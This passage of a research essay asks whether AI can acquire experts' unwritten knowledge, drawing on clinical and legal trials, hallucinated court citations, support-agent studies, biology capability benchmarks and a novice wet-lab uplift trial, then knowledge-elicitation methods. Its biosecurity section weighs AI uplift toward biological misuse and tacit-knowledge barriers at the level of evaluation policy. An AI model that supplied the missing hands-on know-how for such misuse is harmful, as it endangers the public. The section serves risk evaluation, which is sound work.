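Both Penda studies took place in one private network that already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so its clinicians may have had less to gain than those with weaker supervision. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a caution about applying the findings to richer countries, where standards of care are already high. The trial also had a short follow-up, and clinicians may have passed on the tool's advice to colleagues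 in the same building who didn't have it.

### Law students with AI assistance

Trials in law have so far relied on students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested law students on realistic legal tasks. Some were randomly given access to GPT-4, and the work was marked without knowledge of who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently, with the largest gains among the least skilled.

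Newer tools did more for quality. In 2025, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues reported a second randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*. It compared o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a legal research tool, and with no AI. Each of the 127 students, from two universities, did two tasks under each condition, including drafting a contract and writing to a client (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Working lawyers helped develop the tasks. The AI tools improved quality in four of the six tasks and saved time in nearly all of them, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

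Every student worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between students largely cancel out, and the trial gives a fairly clean estimate of how much the tools help a beginner. It cannot show whether they supply an experienced lawyer's judgment. The registered plan, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the tasks as typical of a junior associate's work, which a senior partner would normally review before a client saw it. Researchers could also have partners do the tasks without AI. If students using AI came close to the partners' standard on some tasks but fell far short on others, researchers could look for unwritten knowledge in the tasks where the gap remained.

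In a follow-up trial from April 2026, Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz tested whether students who use AI learn less. The trial included about 100 second- and third-year students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that recent AI tools improved overall performance by nearly 60% and that using them at the start did not reduce students' later understanding of the law. Students who had used AI early did better after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Schwarcz thinks the AI helped them understand the legal framework. That framework is written down, so the result is weak evidence about the judgment that young lawyers acquire over years of practice.

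### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal tools without lawyers using them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, they put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Some vendors had advertised that this method eliminates invented citations.

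The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly said that a source supported a point. By that definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them.

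Some of the reasons involve background knowledge that legal texts leave out because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, judges and lawyers write for other lawyers. A passage may match the question word for word and still be useless because it comes from another jurisdiction or an earlier period. While preparing the test, the team found Lexis+ AI applying an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. An experienced lawyer would probably have noticed the error at once, but so would anyone who looked up whether the case was still good law, because the overruling is a published fact.

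Testing a tool alone separates its errors from a lawyer's mistakes in using it, but doesn't show how many errors would reach a client, or whether lawyers doing the same research unaided would make fewer. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) says that Vincent AI, which vLex sells, hallucinated less often than the students did in Schwarcz's 2025 trial. That is a vendor's account of its own product, but it compares the tool with human error, which is the right comparison.

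The 17% and 33% rates also describe products from 2024. Vendors have since replaced the underlying models, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to current tools.

### Invented citations in court

Some of these errors reach a judge. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In December 2025, it contained about 712 decisions, around 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026, it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

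New cases have begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin, who logs them, largely credits to better AI models and tools. The counts don't measure how often AI invents a citation, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. They also depend on opponents and judges noticing the invented citation and on the judge writing about it. But if more people used AI in 2026 than in 2025, the error rate per AI-assisted filing may have fallen faster than the totals.

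The court decisions in these cases describe lawyers who did not check what they filed, although the cases are sometimes offered as proof that AI lacks a lawyer's judgment. In a Utah case summarised in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an unlicensed clerk used ChatGPT to draft a petition, and neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed it before filing. In a Florida case, one lawyer failed to check a citation and another signed the document without reading it for accuracy. US federal courts already require anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. Florida has since changed its rules to make filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

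Written rules require people to check citations, which they can do by typing them into a free database. When an invented case goes unchecked, the model has made a factual error and a person has failed to follow a known rule, and both failures can be explained without appealing to tacit knowledge.

Experience sometimes helps people detect fabrications. In a Mississippi case, the court became suspicious because the fake authorities fitted the argument unusually well compared with the plaintiff's other citations. In Israel, a judge found that a filing quoted a passage she had never written and attributed it to one of her own judgments. But a clerk who looked up every citation would have caught both fabrications without any instinct for what real case law looks like.

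Hicks separates invented citations from errors that are harder to catch. The last column of this table adds the kind of knowledge each check requires.

| Error | How to catch it | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | Recorded and public |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Read the case carefully | Mostly recorded, with some skill in reading judgments |
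| A later court has overturned the case | Use a service that tracks how courts have treated it | Recorded, though often behind a paywall |
| The brief concedes a point or drops a strong argument | Ask a lawyer who knows the client and the case | Partly unrecorded |

The last kind of error is the most relevant to professional judgment. Hicks describes research by Harvey, the legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A good lawyer may concede a weak point to keep the judge's trust for a stronger one. Telling a wise concession from a harmful one takes knowledge of the judge, the opponent and what the client most wants, much of which may not be in the file. But earlier filings are in the record, so a model that drops a strong argument from them has failed even though it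 could have had the relevant information.

Charlotin's database can't measure such errors, because a bad concession looks like ordinary legal writing and rarely leads a court to mention AI. As invented citations become less common, counting them will be less useful for judging the quality of AI legal work.

### Support staff and the habits of the best agents

The best-known field evidence for the claim that AI can pass on experts' unwritten knowledge comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant. The assistant, based on a GPT-3 family model, suggested replies to customers' messages in real time, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

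The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare the change in productivity among agents who got it with the change over the same period among agents who were still waiting. If customers had easier problems in a given month, productivity would rise in both groups, and the increase would not be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The comparison isolates the tool's effect as long as the two groups would have followed the same trend without it.

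The final version of *Generative AI at Work*, which covers 5,172 support agents, reports that access to an AI assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. An earlier version reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers.

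The economists suggest that the model learned how the best agents handle customers and passed this on to everyone else. This is plausible because the company's training data gave extra weight to successful agents' conversations. In one abstract of *Generative AI at Work*, they describe what the model passed on as the "potentially tacit knowledge" of more able workers, and in a revised abstract as those workers' "best practices". They call the evidence suggestive in both.

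Larger gains for novices don't by themselves show that an AI assistant passed on tacit knowledge. Suppose a support agent needs 28 minutes to deal with a customer, plus time to find the technical answer in the company's documents. A novice spends 12 minutes searching and an expert spends two. If the assistant finds every answer instantly, the novice becomes 43% more productive and the expert only 7%. These invented figures produce the reported pattern even though the assistant supplied only what was already in writing.

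More fluent English is another possible cause. The tool improved agents' fluency, particularly for those based outside the United States, and agents can help customers faster when customers understand their replies the first time. A language model can write fluent English without learning anything from the company's best agents.

Service outages provide better evidence. When software faults made the assistant temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had therefore learned something, because a tool that only saved searching or typing time would not have had this effect. But they might have learned documented answers or useful English phrases rather than tacit knowledge. Agents were also not randomly assigned to follow the suggestions closely, so those who did may have been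 keener to improve.

A more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, casts some doubt on how much problem-solving skill such tools pass on. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI assistance made support agents faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to contact support again. The ratings rose most for the weaker agents. The tool may have taught agents to sound more helpful without making them better at fixing the problem.

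The top fifth of Alibaba's agents got worse, with ratings falling and more customers returning. *Generative AI in Action* warns managers to watch for disrupted workflow among such agents. These agents may also have given up some of their own judgment in favour of suggestions closer to the average, which would resemble the physicians' false reliance. In METR's trial, experienced software developers also worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools, so a tool that helps beginners can get in the way of people who already know what to do.

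If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, their study supports Autor's view that AI can acquire expertise that nobody has put into words. But the chat log records nearly everything a support agent does. Much less is recorded about the best decisions nurses and negotiators make, so the result may not apply to their work.

A company could test the explanation directly by building two versions of the assistant from the same base model, one trained on the conversations of its best agents and the other on those of average agents. Both would have access to the same technical documents, and new staff would be randomly assigned to one or the other. If staff using the first version solved more problems, the difference would have to come from how the best agents work, because both groups would get the same help with fluent English and searching.

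## Laboratory biology: written tests compared with work at the bench

A biologist's notebook leaves out much of the job, unlike a support agent's chat log. Researchers have written tests meant to measure practical laboratory experience, and in a large 2025 trial, beginners attempted laboratory work with AI's help. This makes biology one of the few fields where a written test of know-how can be compared with the work itself.

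This comparison matters to safety evaluators because they worry that AI could help people misuse biology. Methods for much of the work that concerns them are already published, and many evaluators have counted on a lack of practical know-how to stop untrained people from carrying it out. A high score may overstate the danger if the test measures only what a model can say about laboratory work. Evaluators may also understate the danger if know-how is easier to acquire than they assume, or if models can supply it.

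OpenAI's safety rules depend on this judgment. The company rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent this rating as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models.

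### Testing laboratory experience in writing

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions on the "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge" that practical virology requires, with a focus on working out why experiments fail. Experts wrote the questions, some of which include images. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

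Models overtook most experts on this test in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. It scored 64.7% on a sister test about human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group in June 2026, set records on three of the organisation's four knowledge tests.

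The experts' low scores need explaining, since those who took the sister test answered questions chosen to match their own fields. Laboratory experience may be so specialised that a good virologist has never met most of the problems in the test. The marking may also favour one laboratory's solution over another's that is equally sound. In that case, a model could outscore the experts partly by better predicting the question writers' preferences.

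A model that scores 52%, higher than every expert, still gets nearly half the questions wrong. An expert who makes the same mistake on a written test can go back to the bench, see that the remedy has failed and try another, but a beginner may not notice that it has failed.

Like KWBench, the Virology Capabilities Test mainly tests knowledge that specialists could state but have seldom written down. It therefore samples unrecorded knowledge better than a textbook exam does, but it cannot measure manual skill.

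### What developers test

AI developers have drawn on experts' memories in a similar way. For its December 2024 safety report on the o1 models, OpenAI used 50 open-ended questions from virologists and molecular biologists. Each question described a problem from the expert's own career whose solution was not widely known or available elsewhere. Graders compared the models' answers with an ideal answer, and o1 did only slightly better than its predecessor, o1-preview.

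On another test in that report, every model outscored the median expert, who got 57%, but none reached the 80% that OpenAI gives as the experts' consensus score. A claim that AI has overtaken "the experts" may therefore hold for a typical specialist but not for a group of specialists who can consult each other, as they would in a working laboratory.

OpenAI now uses a test called TroubleshootingBench. In its safety report for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the company says the test measures whether models can find and fix real errors in procedures written by experts, where the answer relies on tacit knowledge. OpenAI did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, and the model does worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on the report's biological and chemical evaluations.

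Many older tests no longer distinguish between strong models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, conclude that many biology tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still is, and that recent progress has been concentrated there. In the Beam report, one percentage point separated the five leading models on SecureBio's human pathogen test. Evaluators can learn little from differences that small about whether the newest models add to the risk.

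### Beginners at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

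Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a longer laboratory workflow. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

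AI did seem to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they took about six days less. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a small harm and a large benefit.

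These results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, whose median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The group is small and the differences between types of forecaster are uncertain, but this is the error to expect from people who no longer notice how much they know.

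### Comparing the two kinds of result

A third kind of study falls between the written test and the bench. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which novices did biology tasks entirely on a computer, with or without AI.

| Who did the work | Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | Written troubleshooting questions | Beat 94% of virologists |
| Novices with AI or with the internet only | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
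| Novices with AI or with the internet only | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

The rows use different measures, so subtracting one from another would not give the performance gap. The last two also describe a person working with a model, so they have the same limits as the trials in clinics and law firms. But the middle row shows that novices can benefit greatly from a model when the whole job is done on a screen, so clumsy use of AI cannot fully explain the bench result.

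Manual skill is the obvious candidate for what written tests miss. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Digital video records some of this skill, which Collins calls somatic knowledge, even though nobody has put it into words.

The pattern across tasks fits this explanation less well. AI seemed to help most with a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, though more than half of the internet-only group also managed it. The models often gave wrong answers on another task, which required analysis at a computer before any handwork began.

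Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to see how much of the failure on that second task began at the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as choosing suitable materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed in the bench work. But many had requested both suitable and unsuitable materials and then used the unsuitable ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the bench work with a workable plan. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the earlier count.

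If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. Handwork also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of those 29 failed despite their sound plan. The new count still shows that bad advice, which has nothing to do with tacit knowledge, accounts for part of what looked like a lack of skill.

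Novices also had trouble using the models. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. The Virology Capabilities Test does not measure this difficulty, because an expert has already described the problem in the right technical terms.

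The trial was also too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

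Those models are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. They reasonably expect a new trial to find more benefit, but better advice may not raise completion rates much if people then fail at the bench. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected little change in a repeat trial. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

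No bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, since the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures for two biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for the other. But four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and people who can organise such studies are hard to find. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker written tests.

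A repeat of the study could add a third group whose members exchange messages and photographs with an experienced biologist. This could separate the effects of bad AI advice from the limits of what can be taught in words. If the third group did no better than the AI group, much of what beginners lack would be hard for anyone to teach remotely. If it did far better, the models would be giving worse help than a person can give remotely.

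### Whether tacit knowledge still protects against misuse

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes the historical case that it does. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other sites had to produce. The producers had extensive written procedures and samples but could not make the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. At one site, adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years. The laser builders whom Collins studied, who were not working in secret, had the same trouble with written sources.

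Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that individuals hold only part of the necessary knowledge, and that teams and organisations hold the rest, which tends to disappear when a team breaks up. On this view, the 2025 trial left out some of the hardest parts by supplying a working laboratory and dividing the work into separate tasks. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from a practitioner through repeated failure. Olvera doubts that even the best written tests capture enough of this to predict what someone could do. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), based on interviews with scientists at 12 scientific workplaces, also identifies AI's lack of embodied know-how as one of three barriers to using it in hands-on work.

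The opposing argument is that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but think the simplest routes to misuse do not require it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who completed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb.

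That case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without an apprenticeship, but it involved chemistry, not biology, and people who try and give up are rarely studied. The Soviet programmes attempted something much larger than a lone attacker would, so their difficulties are also an uncertain guide to what a lone attacker would face. The trial gives each side some support. Without a teacher or AI, 42 of 76 beginners learned a task that was supposed to need a mentor, as Jia and colleagues would predict. But only five completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

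After seeing the results, forecasters slightly lowered their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

Automation could change the argument by reducing the handwork users must do themselves. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some results. The person making the request needs less know-how because the laboratory's staff have supplied it, so protection against misuse would depend more on which requests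 the laboratory accepts.

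## Methods for drawing out what experts do not say

The virologists who supplied OpenAI's early troubleshooting questions had to remember problems from their own careers and explain how to solve them. Experts are often bad at this. Psychologists and engineers have worked on this problem for half a century, and their methods give some idea of how much unwritten knowledge a good interviewer can recover.

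### The bottleneck in building expert systems

The engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s depended on specialists' explanations because they had to write the rules into the program by hand. Feigenbaum, who led a Stanford group that built several of the best-known systems, called getting this knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He thought that an expert usually "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

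One of the group's programs, PUFF, diagnosed lung disease. Its engineers went through 100 patients' cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases, with a lung specialist at a San Francisco hospital. They turned the specialist's explanations into rules, such as one that inferred emphysema from a particular combination of abnormal measurements. Then they ran the program on more cases and showed the specialist the results. The rules produced gaps, contradictions and wrong diagnoses, which sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist, and the engineers used these problems to correct the rules. They ended up with 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the specialist agreed about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely their severity ratings had to match.

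All this took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, or under an hour per rule. PUFF was a relatively easy case, though, because it worked from a set of lung measurements and a few facts in the patient's record. The specialist had to explain how to combine these entries, but not how to notice something that nobody had entered. Expert systems for wider use were harder to build and maintain. According to Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition*, the bottleneck in getting knowledge from experts was the main reason these systems never became common in business, where companies chose ordinary databases instead.

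Feigenbaum's group tried two ways around the problem. One program, TEIRESIAS, started from a diagnosis that the expert disagreed with, led the expert back through the reasoning to the faulty step, and prompted the expert for a better rule. Most people find it easier to object to a particular mistake than to list everything they know. Another program, META-DENDRAL, used laboratory measurements of known molecules to infer rules about how molecules break apart, without interviewing experts. In some tests it recreated rules that chemists had supplied earlier. Because it learned from chemical data rather than chemists' decisions, it could replace some of their knowledge but not reveal how they used it.

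### Thinking aloud

The most direct method is to ask experts to think aloud while they solve a problem. The researcher transcribes the recording, divides the transcript into statements and labels each one, for example as an observation, a goal or a hypothesis. The labelled statements become a model of the expert's reasoning. When the research will make strong claims about reasoning, Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, advises having two people label the transcript independently. He says researchers usually look for at least 85% agreement.

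Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain why thinking aloud works least well on the problems an expert knows best. Experts handle familiar problems so quickly and automatically that they have little to report. Unfamiliar problems slow them down and produce fuller commentary, but experts rely less on experience to solve them. Putting thoughts into words can also distort them, and an interviewer who keeps asking "why" may get a sensible explanation that played no part in the decision. Two labellers can agree on how to read a transcript even if it is a poor account of what the expert was thinking.

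Interviewers can learn more by asking for examples. Hoffman's "knowledge audit" includes questions about times when the expert's judgment conflicted with the data, or when the expert spotted something others had missed. Hoffman also describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would clear by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch.

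The forecaster could state this rule, but Hoffman points out that it would hardly be allowed in an official procedure. Engineers who run industrial processes also bend the rules to get their work done. Some professional knowledge is therefore unrecorded because it is unofficial, and people may be reluctant to describe it to an interviewer who works for their employer.

### Going back over one hard case

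The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying fire commanders. The interviewer takes an expert through a single past incident several times:

1. They choose a recent incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed.
2. The expert tells the story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they build a timeline, often with a map, and correct it.
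4. They go through the timeline again, and the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each point and what changed the expert's understanding of the situation.
5. They return to each point where the expert could have acted differently, and discuss the alternatives.

Klein and MacGregor look for incidents that were unusual but not completely new to the experts, who succeeded because of experience and had to think hard enough to remember their thinking. Experts handle routine cases without thinking about them, and in a completely new situation they are close to being beginners.

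In one example, a commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander first considered the usual harness and realised it would not work, then rejected a second standard piece of equipment, and finally thought of using a ladder belt. An ordinary incident report might mention only the ladder belt. The interview also brings out the rejected options, which a trainee or an AI model would need to learn when the standard method fails.

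The method depends on memory. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year or more, but a vivid memory can still be wrong, and dramatic incidents come to mind more easily than ordinary ones. Analysts also have to infer a good deal when deciding what counts as a decision. The best reason to trust this kind of questioning is the study of neonatal nurses described earlier. The nurses identified cues by discussing particular babies, and later work at another hospital confirmed those cues.

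### How much surgeons leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a general name for studies that combine several of these methods. The researcher reads documents, watches the work, interviews experts, has other experts check the results, and writes them up as a list of actions and decisions. Researchers can then compare that list with an expert's unaided description.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) studied how experts teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and checked what they said against a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 points of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). They explained *how* to perform an action only 13% of the time.

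The same experts then had a cognitive task analysis interview. They described an average of 20 steps before the interviewer began prompting them and 31 afterwards. Even with prompting, each expert missed about a third of the list, so a researcher who wants a complete account has to question several people.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube, or shunt, into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Those who had surgical instruments and visual aids gave more complete descriptions. A cognitive task analysis interview produced the most complete description, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, and that surgeon may simply have been better at explaining.

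These are small studies of surgery, and some of the "omissions" could be real differences in how surgeons work. The studies also cannot measure knowledge that is tacit in the strict sense, meaning that nobody can put it into words. Researchers built the cricothyrotomy list from interviews with other surgeons, so it would not include a step of that kind. The studies measured how much experts leave out that someone else in the profession can state. On this evidence, a benchmark maker who asks one specialist to write down what a job involves could easily miss most of the decisions.

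Video can prompt experts' memories too. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts short clips of heart bypass operations and identified 137 separate pieces of mental work. Only 33 were decisions. The rest were 43 pitfalls, 38 strategies and 23 critical communications.

Better descriptions of expert work seem to help learners. Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45% over instruction based on current methods of task analysis. Clark is arguing for the method, however. A learner's gain also doesn't show that a model would benefit as much from the same material.

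### Inventories of practical judgment

Researchers can also ask experts to judge possible actions rather than explain what they know. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner built tacit-knowledge inventories for managers and other professionals. Each item describes a situation at work and lists several responses, which people rate from very bad to very good. The score depends on how closely a person's ratings match those of successful practitioners.

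In an invented item, a junior lawyer discovers an hour before a client call that a partner's advice relies on a repealed regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, experts give an average rating of 6.5 to telling the partner privately and 2 to correcting the document without mentioning it. A candidate who rates these 6 and 5 differs from the experts by 0.5 on the first and 3 on the second. The squared differences add up to 9.25, where zero would be perfect agreement. Because the differences are squared, the second rating accounts for 9 of the 9.25 points.

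Like the script concordance test, an inventory doesn't require experts to explain their judgments, but it rewards agreement with them even where they are wrong. It also points out the problem, such as a repealed regulation, and lists the sensible responses. A model that rates those responses well might never have found the problem in a real file.

### Working out an expert's weights

Policy capturing goes further in relying on what experts do. A researcher collects an expert's judgments on many cases and calculates how much weight the expert gave to each piece of information, or cue. The usual model is a weighted sum:

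judgment = *a* + (*b*₁ × cue 1) + (*b*₂ × cue 2).

Regression, a statistical method, finds the values of *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that bring the formula's results closest to the expert's judgments. Lewis Goldberg used formulas of this kind to imitate 29 clinicians, and the formulas usually outperformed them.

Suppose an engineer rates how urgently four bridges need repair, on a scale from 0 to 100. The engineer sees a corrosion score and a traffic score for each bridge, both out of 10, and says corrosion matters twice as much as traffic.

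| Corrosion | Traffic | Engineer's rating | Fitted formula | Formula with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 60 | 61 | 43 |
| 8 | 2 | 42 | 43 | 61 |
| 8 | 8 | 80 | 79 | 79 |

Raising corrosion from 2 to 8 adds 16 points to the rating on a quiet bridge (from 26 to 42) and 20 on a busy one (from 60 to 80). The average is 18 points over six steps, or 3 points per step. Raising traffic from 2 to 8 adds 34 points when corrosion is 2 and 38 when it is 8. The average is 36 points, or 6 per step. The fitted formula is therefore 7 + 3 × corrosion + 6 × traffic, and it comes within one point of every rating.

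The engineer gave traffic twice the weight of corrosion, the reverse of what the engineer said. The last column swaps the two weights to match the engineer's description. Those weights would put the corroded, quiet bridge ahead of the sound, busy one, but the engineer ranked the busy one higher.

A real study would need many more than four judgments, and cases in which the cues vary separately. If the busiest bridges were also the most corroded, nobody could tell which cue the engineer was responding to. A weighted sum also misses exceptions, such as a rule that any bridge with a corrosion score of 10 must close at once. Klein and MacGregor warn that a formula can predict judgments well without resembling the thinking behind them. The engineer may have meant that corrosion is the first thing to check.

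Even when the weights accurately describe how the engineer rates bridges, they don't show whether that policy is better than the one the engineer describes. The engineer may be describing how they believe bridges *should* be ranked, and a record of which bridges failed might support that view. A model trained only on the ratings would learn the policy the ratings follow. It would also learn nothing about a cue the researcher left out, such as an odd noise under a passing lorry.

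### Inferring tutors' methods from transcripts

Policy capturing produces numbers, which are hard to teach to a beginner. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model read what expert tutors wrote to pupils and describe the tutors' method in plain English.

The transcripts came from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used 700 short online exchanges in which a pupil in the first five years of American primary school made a mistake in mathematics. In one, the pupil said that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, had ten left. The novice tutor praised the attempt and awarded a point. The team asked an expert to reply to the same mistake, and the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

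The team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and reduced their method to three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues used these steps to represent what experts can say about their own work. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, with the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

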